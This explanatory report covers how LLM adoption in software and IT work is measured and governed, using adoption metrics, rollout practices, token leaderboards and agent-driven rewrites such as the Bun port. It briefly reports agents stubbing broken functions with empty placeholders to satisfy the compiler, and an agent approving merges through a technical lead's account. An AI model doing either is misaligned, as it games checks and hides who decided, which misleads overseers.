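# How far language models have been adopted in software engineering and IT work, and how we can know

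## What counts as adopting a language model in software and IT work

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on large amounts of text and code to produce text or code in reply to a prompt. Software developers have used LLMs to help write programs since 2021, and adopted them quickly. IT operations staff, who keep finished programs running, have been more cautious. In both kinds of work, a person usually still checks the model's output.

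It is hard to measure how far language models have been adopted in software and IT work. One developer's experience is weak evidence about other developers, and finished code seldom shows whether a person or a model wrote it. People also use "adoption" for at least six different quantities, and within a single firm the largest can be many times the smallest.

### One change, from ticket to live system

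Suppose the payment page of an online shop rejects postcodes that contain a space. A customer complains, and someone at the shop writes a ticket, a short description of a problem to fix or a feature to add. The team assigns the ticket to a developer.

The shop's program is in a repository, which stores a project's code and the history of its changes. The developer opens a branch, a separate line of work where mistakes do not affect the main code. The developer then edits the files in an integrated development environment (IDE), a text editor with built-in tools for finding errors. Once the fix works, the developer records it as a commit, one saved change with an author and a message such as "accept spaces in postcodes".

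The developer then opens a pull request, a set of commits submitted for review before it joins the main code. Automated tests run on the new version. In code review, another developer reads the change, comments on particular lines and may ask for corrections. After approval, someone merges the pull request into the main code. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company whose site hosts much of the world's public code, describes this sequence in its guide for new users and notes that some repositories require an approving review before a merge. In others, review is a matter of custom. GitHub keeps the comments and commits after the merge, which is why so much research on AI and programming uses its records.

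A merged change still has to reach customers. The team packages the code as a release, a numbered version with a list of what changed, and deploys it to production, the live system. If the new version breaks payments, for example, the team either goes back to the old one (a rollback) or rushes out a small repair (a hotfix). Harvey, in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, gives the standard measures for this stage. DORA is a long-running research programme on how teams deliver software. The change fail rate is the share of deployments that need immediate intervention. The deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only because of an incident in production. Together they measure delivery instability. DORA also measures "change lead time", but only from commit to deployment, so the figure would not change if a tool halved the time a developer spends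 writing code.

Operations takes over the postcode fix from here. At Google, the engineers who do this work are called site reliability engineers. *Tenets of SRE* (Sloss, 2017) lists their responsibilities as availability, speed, efficiency, change management, monitoring, emergency response and capacity planning. Much of this work is reading logs, watching graphs and deciding how to respond to problems, so a count of model-written lines misses most of it.

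### From completion to agents

The tools first helped with typing code and have since spread to later steps in this sequence. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) puts the share for 2020 at zero, because no mainstream AI coding assistant was available before 2021. The early assistants offered code completion, which proposes the next few lines as the developer types. The developer accepts, edits or ignores them. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, developers also began to paste code into a chat window and ask about it, and by September 2023 GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two widely used assistants, had chat inside the editor. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, date the next step to early 2025, when tools began to edit several files, run the tests and try again while the developer watched. In May 2025 GitHub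 released a version of Copilot that developers can assign a ticket to. It works on a remote machine and opens a draft pull request.

A coding assistant suggests code or answers questions while a person writes the program. A coding agent carries out a task over many steps, editing files and running commands by itself. The boundary isn't sharp, because Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work under close supervision or alone. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the difference lies more in the size of the task and the degree of supervision than in the product. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) describes how using an agent changes the developer's job from writing code to directing tasks.

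A finding about "AI coding tools" therefore means little without the date of the tools. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. Commits rose by about 40% with code completion, by 140% once developers added supervised agents, and by 180% once they also added autonomous agents. The effects also changed when major new models came out. A sound experiment from 2023 can describe a tool that few people would choose now. The date matters even when a study names the product, because vendors keep changing the harness, the layer of software around the model that governs how an agent behaves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) studies how those changes affect the quality of the agent's work.

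The shift to agents also made AI use easier for outsiders to see, because agents leave configuration files and co-author lines in a repository, while completion leaves no explicit trace (*Agentic Much?*, 2026). A chart of AI traces in public code will therefore show a steep rise from 2025, no matter how many developers had already been accepting completions for years.

### Five adoption rates for one firm

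A hypothetical firm has 100 developers. Ninety have a licence for an AI coding tool, eighty used it at least once this month, and fifty use it every working day. Forty per cent of the lines of code the firm accepted this month came from a model. Five per cent of its changes ship without anyone reviewing them. A report could give any of these figures as the firm's adoption rate.

| Figure | What it counts | How a report could put it |
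|---|---|---|
| 90% | Access | "Nine in ten of our developers have AI" |
| 80% | Any use in a month | "Four in five developers use AI" |
| 50% | Daily use | "Half our developers have adopted AI" |
| 40% | Share of code | "AI writes 40% of our code" |
| 5% | Changes without review | "Only 5% of our work runs on AI without a human check" |

The last line is somewhat overstated, because the 5% may include changes that people wrote by hand. The other lines are fair descriptions of the same firm in the same month.

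Access is the easiest to count because the firm pays for licences. Ten licence holders never opened the tool this month, so the count overstates use. It can also understate use, because a developer without a licence can paste code into a free chatbot.

A figure for "any use" depends on the denominator and on how much use counts. The firm's 80 users are 80% of its developers but 89% of its licence holders, and a vendor may well quote the higher figure. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* defines "agent adoption" as the percentage of licensed active users who tried an agent in the current calendar month. If 40 of the 80 users tried an agent just once that month, the dashboard would show 50% agent adoption.

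Survey wording has the same problem. From 2023 to 2025, the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about AI tools in the respondent's "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in their "role at work" and dropped the question that had identified professional developers, as Our World in Data notes beside its chart. The US Census Bureau's survey of businesses shows how much such a change can matter. In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and asked about any business function instead. Measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, and St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question.

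Adoption figures also depend on how often someone must use a tool to count as a user. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 41% of US workers used generative AI at work in late 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. GitHub warns that a plain count of active users treats someone who occasionally accepts a completion the same as someone who runs several agents all day. It therefore groups users by the kind of tool they use on at least two days in 28. Under this scheme, a developer who asks the chat questions every day but never has the tool insert code is still classed as a "passive user".

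No figure in the firm's list gives the share of tasks that involve a model. Licence records and line counts can't show this, so developers have to be asked what they do and which parts involve a model. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) did this for US workers in general in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, and they distinguish their task measures from those that other researchers derive from chat logs. The share can vary widely between two people who both answer "yes" when asked if they use AI. One developer may use a model for every test and never for design, and another only to look up a forgotten command. EIG (2026), a US policy research group, makes the same point about AI use in general, whether firms have built it into their processes or workers use it ad hoc.

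The share of code sounds like the hardest number of the lot, and it needs the most care. In a 2024 account of Google's completion tool, Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, spelled out the formula:

share = accepted characters ÷ (typed characters + accepted characters)

The denominator excludes characters that the developer pastes from elsewhere. If a developer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from the model and pastes 400, the share is 50%, but it would be 30% if pasted text counted. Google's share was 50% at the time, while engineers accepted 37% of the suggestions they saw from the same tool. GitHub counts lines as they enter the editor, so its total includes a suggestion that the developer accepts and then deletes by hand ten minutes later.

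The share of code written by a model also doesn't show how many developers used the model to write code. Suppose the invented firm accepted 100,000 lines this month, 40,000 of them from a model. Eighty developers might have contributed 500 model-written lines each, or ten might have handed whole features to agents and contributed 4,000 each while the other seventy only asked questions.

The remaining kind of adoption is use without human checking, which a firm can't measure just by counting unreviewed changes. If it shipped 1,000 changes this month and 50 had no review, all 50 might be spelling corrections that people made by hand, in which case no model-written change escaped review. But if 400 of the changes contained model-written code and all 50 were among them, one in eight of those 400 went unreviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests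 from agents in popular repositories and found no recorded review on 61% of them. Other agents were the only reviewers on most of the rest, which leaves about 16% with a human reviewer on record. The paper cautions that a missing review doesn't prove nobody read the change, since a maintainer can read it without leaving a comment. Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

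When a study covers many firms, the unit of counting matters as much as the measure. Allen compares three US surveys from the end of 2025 and reports that 18% of firms used AI, but 78% of the workforce was employed at a firm that did. Firm size probably explains much of the gap. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all US firms but employ about 27% of workers, and the largest firms are the heaviest adopters. Researchers who study public code count projects instead, and their threshold for adoption can be very low. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* counts a repository as an adopter from the first month in which an agent opens a pull request. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that projects ranged from those with a handful of agent co-authored commits to those where agents had co-authored the majority.

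### Use, speed and reliability

Even complete adoption figures would measure only how many people use the tools and how much they use them. Finding out whether the tools make work faster requires a comparison with how long the same work would have taken without them.

GitHub offers customers an "adoption multiplier", which divides the average number of pull requests merged by engaged users by the average for passive users. In GitHub's example, engaged users merge 20 a month and passive users 10, so the multiplier is two. Reading this as the tool's effect could overstate it, because the busiest developers may have been the first to take up the tool and would have merged more pull requests anyway. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks observed differ from those left out. Demirer and colleagues tried to limit it by matching each adopter with a developer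 from a year earlier who had been about as active over the preceding twelve weeks. Such matching helps, but it cannot rule out that people adopt a tool just as they start a big project.

The answer also depends on which stage of development one measures. In the same study, commits rose 180% but releases rose only 30%. By that comparison, pass-through, the share of a gain in coding that shows up as more finished software, was about one sixth.

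Measuring reliability requires evidence from after the release, such as failed deployments, security flaws and bugs that surface months later. It also requires code provenance, which means knowing where a piece of code came from and whether a person or a model wrote it. Otherwise nobody can tell which failures the model caused. GitHub reasonably treats a rising acceptance rate as a sign of growing trust, but developers can trust code that is wrong, so acceptance rates can't replace this evidence. The three answers can also differ, since every developer at the invented firm could use the tool daily while releases stayed flat and outages rose.

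Personal accounts and company statements show in detail how someone works with the tools, but not how common that way of working is. Surveys reach thousands of people but rely mostly on self-report, people's own estimates of how much they use the tools or gain from them. In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly decide who may use the tool on which task. This makes it much clearer what the tool caused, but only for those tasks and the tools available at the time. Firms also hold telemetry, the records that work tools produce automatically. It covers months of real work but seldom comes with a fair comparison group. Some open-source commits have a trailer, a line at the end of the message that can name an AI tool as co-author, and researchers can count these where developers have left them in. For unlabelled code, they can train a classifier, a program that estimates from the code itself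 whether a model wrote it, but they must allow for its mistakes. Bug reports, security scans and outage records are the most direct evidence of reliability, though they rarely identify who or what wrote the faulty line. Much IT operations work produces no code, so the evidence there has to come from incidents and how staff handled them.

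## How organisations bring the tools into their work

Before developers can use a model openly at work, their organisation has to allow it, pay for it and decide what it may access or change. These decisions are separate, which is one reason a firm can have licences for 90% of its developers while only half use the model daily. Much of the use that researchers and journalists documented in 2025 and 2026 was provisional integration, meaning regular use that is checked, limited and revocable.

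### From first enquiries to agent permissions

If the hypothetical firm of 100 developers has no AI tools yet, its rollout might go through five steps: gathering information, security and legal approval, a small pilot, licences for everyone, and wider permissions for agents. A real firm may merge or skip some of these, and its developers may be using free chatbots before the first step begins.

While gathering information, the firm decides what it wants a tool for and which products to look at more closely. This work can stall because nobody knows whether it is welcome. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the yearly DORA report, quotes a developer who held back because nobody on the team was talking about AI. The developer's firm had a policy, but it mostly covered what client information staff could enter. Another interviewee doubted that many client companies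 were ready, because their data was scattered across the business and had no standard format.

Security and legal staff then decide which code and data may leave the firm, on what contract terms, and who checks the licensing of generated code. The online shop might let a vendor's model read its payment code but not a log full of customers' addresses. Developers often can't tell where such data goes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), two of the 17 developers interviewed, all of whom used agents at work, raised this worry, one of them about customer data. Approval can be even slower for embedded software, the programs built into machines and devices. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) describes firms that added licensing audits and an internal approval step before AI-generated code could enter production, and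 reports that a compliance team or an appointed "AI champion" often reviews the legal and ethical side.

A pilot should show which of the firm's own tasks the tool helps with, if any. The firm may end the pilot if results are poor or the price is high. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025), a study at the German business-software company SAP, gives an idea of what a careful pilot can find. The study covered four days, with test sessions at the start and end and normal work in between. In the sessions, developers did short tasks such as debugging and writing documentation, and half of them did the first session without GitHub Copilot. Moderate use of either code completion or chat shortened the tasks and made them feel less demanding. Using both in one task reduced those benefits. During normal work, the developers felt more productive with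 AI but also reported a higher mental load.

*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper on the same 22 developers, found that they were most satisfied with AI on repetitive, structured tasks and that taking part had made them more deliberate users. The researchers had also encouraged everyone to use AI for at least an hour a day. People in a pilot get attention and encouragement that later licence holders won't, so a pilot with good results can overstate what a full rollout will bring.

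Once everyone has a licence, the firm decides how much each person may spend and whether use is optional or expected. The obstacle at this stage is mostly money, because vendors increasingly charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. A Bain consultant told the Associated Press that clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month (ABC News, *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending*, 2026). The consultant gave the example of $200 per developer per month, which comes to $4 million a month for a firm with 20,000 developers.

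An organisation that has licensed an agent must still decide which files it may edit, which commands it may run, and whether it may reach the live system or merge its own work. In DORA's 2025 survey, 61% of respondents never let AI work in the background and make changes without direct oversight. That share has probably fallen since, given how quickly agents have spread in public code. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) cites a survey in which security and risk were the most commonly named barrier to wider use of agents, named by 62% of organisations. The people who use an agent may also be far removed from those who decide how it is set up. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to ask another team to connect the agent, and had no say over which model it ran on.

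### Four marks of provisional integration

An outside observer could recognise provisional integration by four signs: a person approves changes before they are merged into the main code, some tasks or systems are off limits, the firm can withdraw access and budgets, and it can replace the vendor. A firm may show only some of these signs.

Human approval covers a wide range of practices. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read and approved every line, because teammates relied on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Another checked an agent's changes to an old codebase more strictly than changes from a colleague. A third was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a quick prototype. The developers generally gave the agent small tasks and inspected the results, and hardly any watched it work. Some took passing tests or a sensible-looking plan as good evidence that the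 code was right. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 were experienced users, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer at Itaú Unibanco, a large Brazilian bank, built a digital-signature service with four AI agents. The standard instructions for each task had a section on forbidden actions, which could list files the agent must not touch, changes that needed a human decision, and security rules. The engineer also divided the work by how much judgement it needed. Business rules and anything users would see were "core" work, and the engineer reviewed each piece of code generated for it. An agent handled routine infrastructure on its own. Automated checks then had to pass, and a person tested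 each feature before approving its release to production.

A written prohibition works only if the agent obeys it, and one developer in the Microsoft interviews complained that agents sometimes went off on a tangent. A block in the tool's settings is firmer, such as the deny list another developer used to stop an agent deleting things. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for agents, of which only 14.5% contained security or governance constraints, though some projects whose files had none may have set limits elsewhere. Open-source projects also publish rules for contributors. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 such policies from popular projects and describes them as mainly regulating AI use, with outright bans less common.

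Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month in token spending per coding tool, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg (*Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, 2026). The cap covers only agentic tools such as Cursor and Claude Code, and an engineer with two of them could still spend $3,000 a month. It is well above the $200 in the Bain example, so it probably restrains only the minority of developers who use the tools heavily.

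Some companies have also switched vendors. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a software company with a public "2x" goal for its engineering output. The company dropped Cursor in February 2026, about seven months after its records of Claude Code use began. Microsoft reportedly started cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May 2026 and moved engineers to its own GitHub Copilot CLI (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*). Both companies had another tool to move people to, so these cases show that a firm can replace a particular vendor, which is much easier than giving up AI altogether.

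The "2x" company also shows that an organisation can have some of the marks without the others. It replaced a vendor but set no token budgets and no limit on the number of licences.

### Practices that go with better results

Google's 2025 DORA report examined the conditions under which AI use is associated with better results. Its researchers drew on 78 interviews, expert opinion and earlier studies to pick 15 candidate practices, then asked about them in the survey. Seven of the 15 were included in the "AI capabilities model". For each practice, the analysis compared heavier and lighter AI users and checked whether the gap between them was wider where the practice was stronger. For instance, heavier AI use was associated with a medium-sized improvement in organisational performance where the organisation's AI policy was very clear, but there was no substantiated link where the policy was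 very unclear.

Four of the seven concern how a firm organises its development work:

| Practice | Where it is strong, heavier AI use goes with | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, well-communicated AI policy | Higher individual effectiveness and organisational performance, less friction | None reported |
| Small batches of work | Better product performance, less friction | Slightly smaller gain in individual effectiveness |
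| Version control | Higher individual effectiveness (frequent commits), better team performance (frequent rollbacks) | None reported |
| Good internal platforms | Better organisational performance | More friction |

An internal platform is a set of tools and services that many of a firm's teams share. The report suggests that a good platform may cause friction by blocking risky uses of AI, in which case some of the friction is intended. It also suggests that AI makes people feel effective by producing a lot of code quickly, and that small batches limit this. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't test them. Of the remaining practices, two concern the quality of internal data and the tools' access to it. The last is a focus on users' needs. On teams that lacked this focus, heavier AI use was associated with worse team performance.

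All of these are associations. According to its notes, the report compares people and makes no claims about causes, whereas the previous year's report described "effects". A well-run firm may write a clear policy and also get more out of AI, without the policy causing the gains. The same respondents also rated both the practice and the results, so a person who likes their employer could score both highly.

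Two of the four questions in Google's policy measure ask whether AI use feels expected and whether the organisation supports experiments with it. A firm with a clear ban would therefore score badly, even though Google presents the measure as showing how clear a policy is, whatever the policy says. The result may owe as much to encouragement as to clarity, so a manager who only rewrites the policy document could be disappointed.

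### Usage targets and spending caps

Organisations can also encourage AI use by setting targets. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began to track token consumption on internal leaderboards in 2026. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times finding that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Amazon had told staff that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching it anyway. 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated* reports that one employee admitted to cheating after managers complained of too little AI use.

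Amazon closed its AI leaderboard and said the leaderboard had served its purpose of encouraging people to try the tools. A spokesperson added that a group of employees had built it and had never meant to promote use for its own sake, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating*. The accounts of cheating come from unnamed staff and don't show how many people cheated.

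A usage target invites this because the firm wants useful work but counts tokens, which are much easier to produce. A developer who leaves an agent rewriting the same comments all night uses millions of tokens and scores higher than a colleague who fixes the postcode bug with one well-aimed question. Roytburg connects the Amazon case to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. A weekly-use target is even easier to meet, because one idle question a week is enough.

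An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. They averaged roughly 700 million tokens each, far more text than anyone could read in a month. Meta also considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore (2026) in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*.

Uber ranked its teams by total AI use, and its 2026 budget for AI coding tools ran out in four months. Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* reports that 95% of its engineers used AI tools every month. But Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said it was very hard to connect the usage figures to more useful features for customers, Angelo reports. The tools may still have helped, but the usage figures couldn't show whether they did, which is what Uber's managers wanted to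 know.

Other firms also moved to limit staff use of AI at about the same time. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists Meta and AT&T among those capping it by June, and *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) reports that Microsoft set new limits by August. But Databricks, a data-software company, still set no ceiling on its engineers' AI budgets, according to *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* (张), a Chinese-language article.

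These swings make it harder to measure adoption from a firm's records. Token counts from early 2026 may include work that nobody needed, and a fall that summer may reflect a new cap rather than developers finding the tools less useful. To interpret the counts, one has to know what the firm was rewarding and limiting at the time.

### Where the arrangement is no longer provisional

Some organisations have gone further and reorganised work around agents, which makes the decision harder to reverse. The best-documented example is the project at the bank Itaú, which was planned for a team of four over six sprints (fixed work periods of three weeks each). One engineer working with agents delivered all five features in three sprints. The engineer accepted 90% of the generated code at first review without structural changes, and no defects turned up after release.

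Comparing the project with its plan probably overstates the time saved, however. According to Vilas Boas and colleagues, the team of four had previously delivered four or five features in four sprints. At that pace it would have needed four or five sprints for this project, so the time saved looks more like a quarter to two fifths than a half. The saving in staff is still large, even though the engineer needed an accessibility specialist to sign off each feature and other people to help test it. Tasks still took 15 to 20 days to complete even as output rose, which Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute to waiting for tests and approvals. The engineer, who ran the project and collected the data, was also one of the paper's authors, so an independent repeat of the study would be very useful.

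The project kept several features of provisional integration, including forbidden actions and a human decision before release, but it gave up much of the ability to return to working without agents. If the bank withdrew the agents halfway through such a project, one person would face the work of four. The engineer had eight years' experience, four of them at the bank, and was the only person who understood the whole product. The paper calls this a single point of failure and recommends two engineers with a part-time product strategist, an arrangement it did not test. Even without any reorganisation, habit can make the tools hard to withdraw, since some developers now refuse to work without AI.

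Elsewhere, human approval has weakened. Agents can produce changes faster than people can review them, and many agent pull requests in public repositories show no review. Even a recorded approval may not mean that a person reviewed the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that 27% of recent merges at a London fintech startup rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. GitHub's Copilot can now also give approvals that count towards the number a repository requires. An observer looking for human approval therefore has to find out who made the decision, because the name on the record may not show this. Some firms have moved back towards stricter checks after outages.

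## Personal accounts and company statements

Much of what outsiders know about working with agents comes from reports like the one on the Itaú project, in which someone describes work they have finished. One such report can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how many other developers could do it or what the average developer gains. Company announcements about how much of their code AI writes have the same weakness, although the percentages make them look like measurements.

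### Two rewrites that worked

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and the port took 11 days. In Zig, programmers have to release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it, and a mistake can cause a leak or a crash. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is an unusually full record of the work.

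Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's model, how to translate common patterns in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated all 1,448 files. One copy wrote each piece, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. None of the translated code worked at first. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then started on the failing tests. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted.

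Some of the agents interfered with each other's unsaved work, and when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the broken functions with empty placeholders. Sumner mostly corrected these problems by changing the agents' instructions and letting them redo the work.

GitHub's rewrite was more gradual. It replaced the Copilot runtime, the software that runs an agent's sessions, tools and calls to a model, with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, drove most of the work with support from a team, and that the tokens cost about $120,000. The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases during the rewrite.

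Both cases go against a rule that many engineers had held for decades, that a program should not be rewritten from scratch. In 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called doing so the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* raises a newer doubt. It quotes a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", and calls it "dangerously naive" to expect a few engineers to modernise a multi-million-line system in months. Sumner's port averaged about 49,000 lines a day, which is faster than the advertised goal, so the pace is possible. But the warning was about much larger systems, including those in government and finance, and a bank whose old code has few tests would be in a far worse position than Sumner was.

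### Who writes, and about what

Sumner set aside a week to see whether a new model could do the port, and at first didn't expect it to succeed. If the attempt had failed, Bun would have stayed in Zig and there would probably be no post about it. Suppose 100 teams try a similar rewrite and ten succeed. Five of the successful teams publish an account, but only two of the 90 that failed do. A reader who finds all seven accounts may conclude that about 70% of such rewrites work, when the true rate is 10%. These numbers are invented. The real success rate could be much higher or lower, and is unknown because nobody keeps a register of abandoned rewrites.

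Published successes also tend to involve rewriting an existing program. Engineer's Codex lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord as well, and explains that they suit agents because an agent can check its work against the old program, which acts as a specification. In *Grit*, Chacon describes how agents ported Git, which keeps the change history in most repositories, to Rust until the port passed Git's entire test suite. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than the language being replaced, so they ran unchanged on the Rust version.

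Most tickets come without such an answer key. For the postcode bug at the online shop, someone has to decide whether the form should also accept foreign postcodes, and an older version of the program can't be used to check that decision. Tests can miss errors even in a port. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, where the new version broke something that had worked, all since repaired. One came from a check that looked almost the same in both languages. Rust removes that kind of check from the released version of a program, and this one also did necessary work, which was removed with it.

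Agents can build new software too. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that the company started with no human-written code. After five months it had about a million lines, and three engineers directing the Codex agent had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. This is good evidence that a small team can produce a lot of new code this way, but it doesn't show how long the same product would have taken by hand or how much of the code it needed.

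### Twenty colleagues, two opinions

A developer might answer that the evidence is better than one blog post, because all twenty people on the team use agents and swear by them. But colleagues resemble each other. They work on the same code with the tools their firm licensed, and they pick up habits from one another. Twenty of them therefore reveal less about developers in general than twenty strangers would. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

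effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people asked and ρ is the correlation between any two colleagues' answers. It is 0 if one person's answer gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always agree. For 20 colleagues with a correlation of 0.5:

20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 1.9

Twenty enthusiastic colleagues then give about as much information as two unrelated developers. The formula follows from the uncertainty of an average. If single answers have variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ² ÷ n, because individual differences cancel out. Whatever the colleagues share doesn't cancel out, so if their answers have correlation ρ, the variance rises to (σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ). The effective sample size is the number of independent people whose average would be just as uncertain.

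Asking more colleagues hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 colleagues provide only as much information as 1.99 independent people, and adding more can never raise that figure above two. Asking one person at each of 20 unrelated firms would be much better. The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.5. At 0.1, the same 20 colleagues provide as much information as nearly seven independent people. The formula also accounts only for chance. If the whole team is unusual, perhaps because the firm sells AI tools, its average will be biased however many members are asked.

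This doesn't matter to a manager who only wants to know how that team works, but it does when someone generalizes from "everyone I know" to "everyone". It also matters when people who read the same forums and follow the same few programmers generalize from what they see there.

### Faster than what?

Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port Bun by hand. Sumner is well placed to make this guess, but adds that the team would never have attempted a manual port. Realistically, it would have stayed with Zig and kept fixing the bugs. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) likewise describes a rewrite of this size as impractical before agents. Both of these large time savings are therefore relative to a project that nobody would have started.

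Bun's owner got better software for its money. The port used tokens worth about $165,000 at the prices outside customers pay. In one of Sumner's tests, which repeats a build 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB in the last Zig version to 609 MB in the Rust version, after further work on leaks. Sumner also counts 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes. These comparisons are much more reliable than the guess about three engineers, because anyone can run both versions.

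The estimate for Copilot is even less precise. Downie (2026), in *Making the migration affordable*, quotes Toub's view that the job would once have taken "a whole team of developers a year or two". That could mean five person-years of work (five people for one year) or twenty (ten people for two years), so the estimated saving could vary by a factor of four.

Accounts can also leave out some of the work. GitHub promoted the rewrite as the achievement of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) admits to giving a video a similar title, but points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programs. Toub counted about three weeks of personal time plus the tokens, but not the teammates' hours. Bun's 11 days cover only the time up to the merge. Nearly eight weeks later, the Rust version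 was still available only as a preview, though Claude Code was already running on it, and the team had been through 11 rounds of security review.

Even an honest writer may misremember how long a task took. Someone who gives an agent a task, answers email for 20 minutes and then spends 10 minutes checking the result could say the task took 10 minutes or half an hour. Without notes, the answer probably depends on how well the task went. In a 2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had made them faster, but measured times showed that it had slowed them down.

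### Which tools, and who sells them

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated. By late January 2026, he was describing the biggest change to his coding routine in two decades. Both statements may have been accurate when he made them. A reader who sees only the first, without its date, will get a badly outdated picture of the tools.

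Accounts can also describe work done with tools that most people can't use. Sumner did much of the port with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, which ordinary developers couldn't get at the time. Gergely, the journalist behind the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he later met Sumner, US export controls had made the model unavailable to everyone. For a while, outsiders couldn't have repeated the port with the same model.

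Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the port, and the post opens with that disclosure. Toub works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and OpenAI sells Codex. These interests don't make the accounts false, and Sumner is franker about mistakes than most. They probably have a bigger effect on which projects a company writes about, since it has little reason to spend weeks documenting one where its product failed. Critics have interests too. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, the language Sumner had just abandoned, writes in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that Sumner's early approach led to "mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering".

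### Accounts of failure

A single well-documented failure shows that the tools don't always help, just as one successful port shows that they sometimes can, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Accounts like *Why I Stop Using GitHub Copilot 2.0 for Rust 1.85 Development* are also self-selected, because people who give up a tool in frustration have a reason to write about it that people who find it mildly useful lack.

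According to the post, missing features in the tool cause 14 hours of debugging a week. Few people could recall six months of debugging to the nearest hour, so a figure this exact is only as reliable as the log behind it. Some of those hours would have been spent debugging even without AI. The time lost to the tool is therefore the difference between debugging time with and without it, and estimating that requires a period of similar work done by hand. Ten colleagues who agreed that the tool is useless would add little evidence if they had all struggled with the same codebase.

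One advantage of failures as evidence is that a precise account of how a tool went wrong can warn others even if nobody knows how often it happens. Sumner's report that agents filled in empty placeholders to satisfy the compiler is useful to anyone planning a port, whether the problem is common or rare.

### Code shares that companies announce

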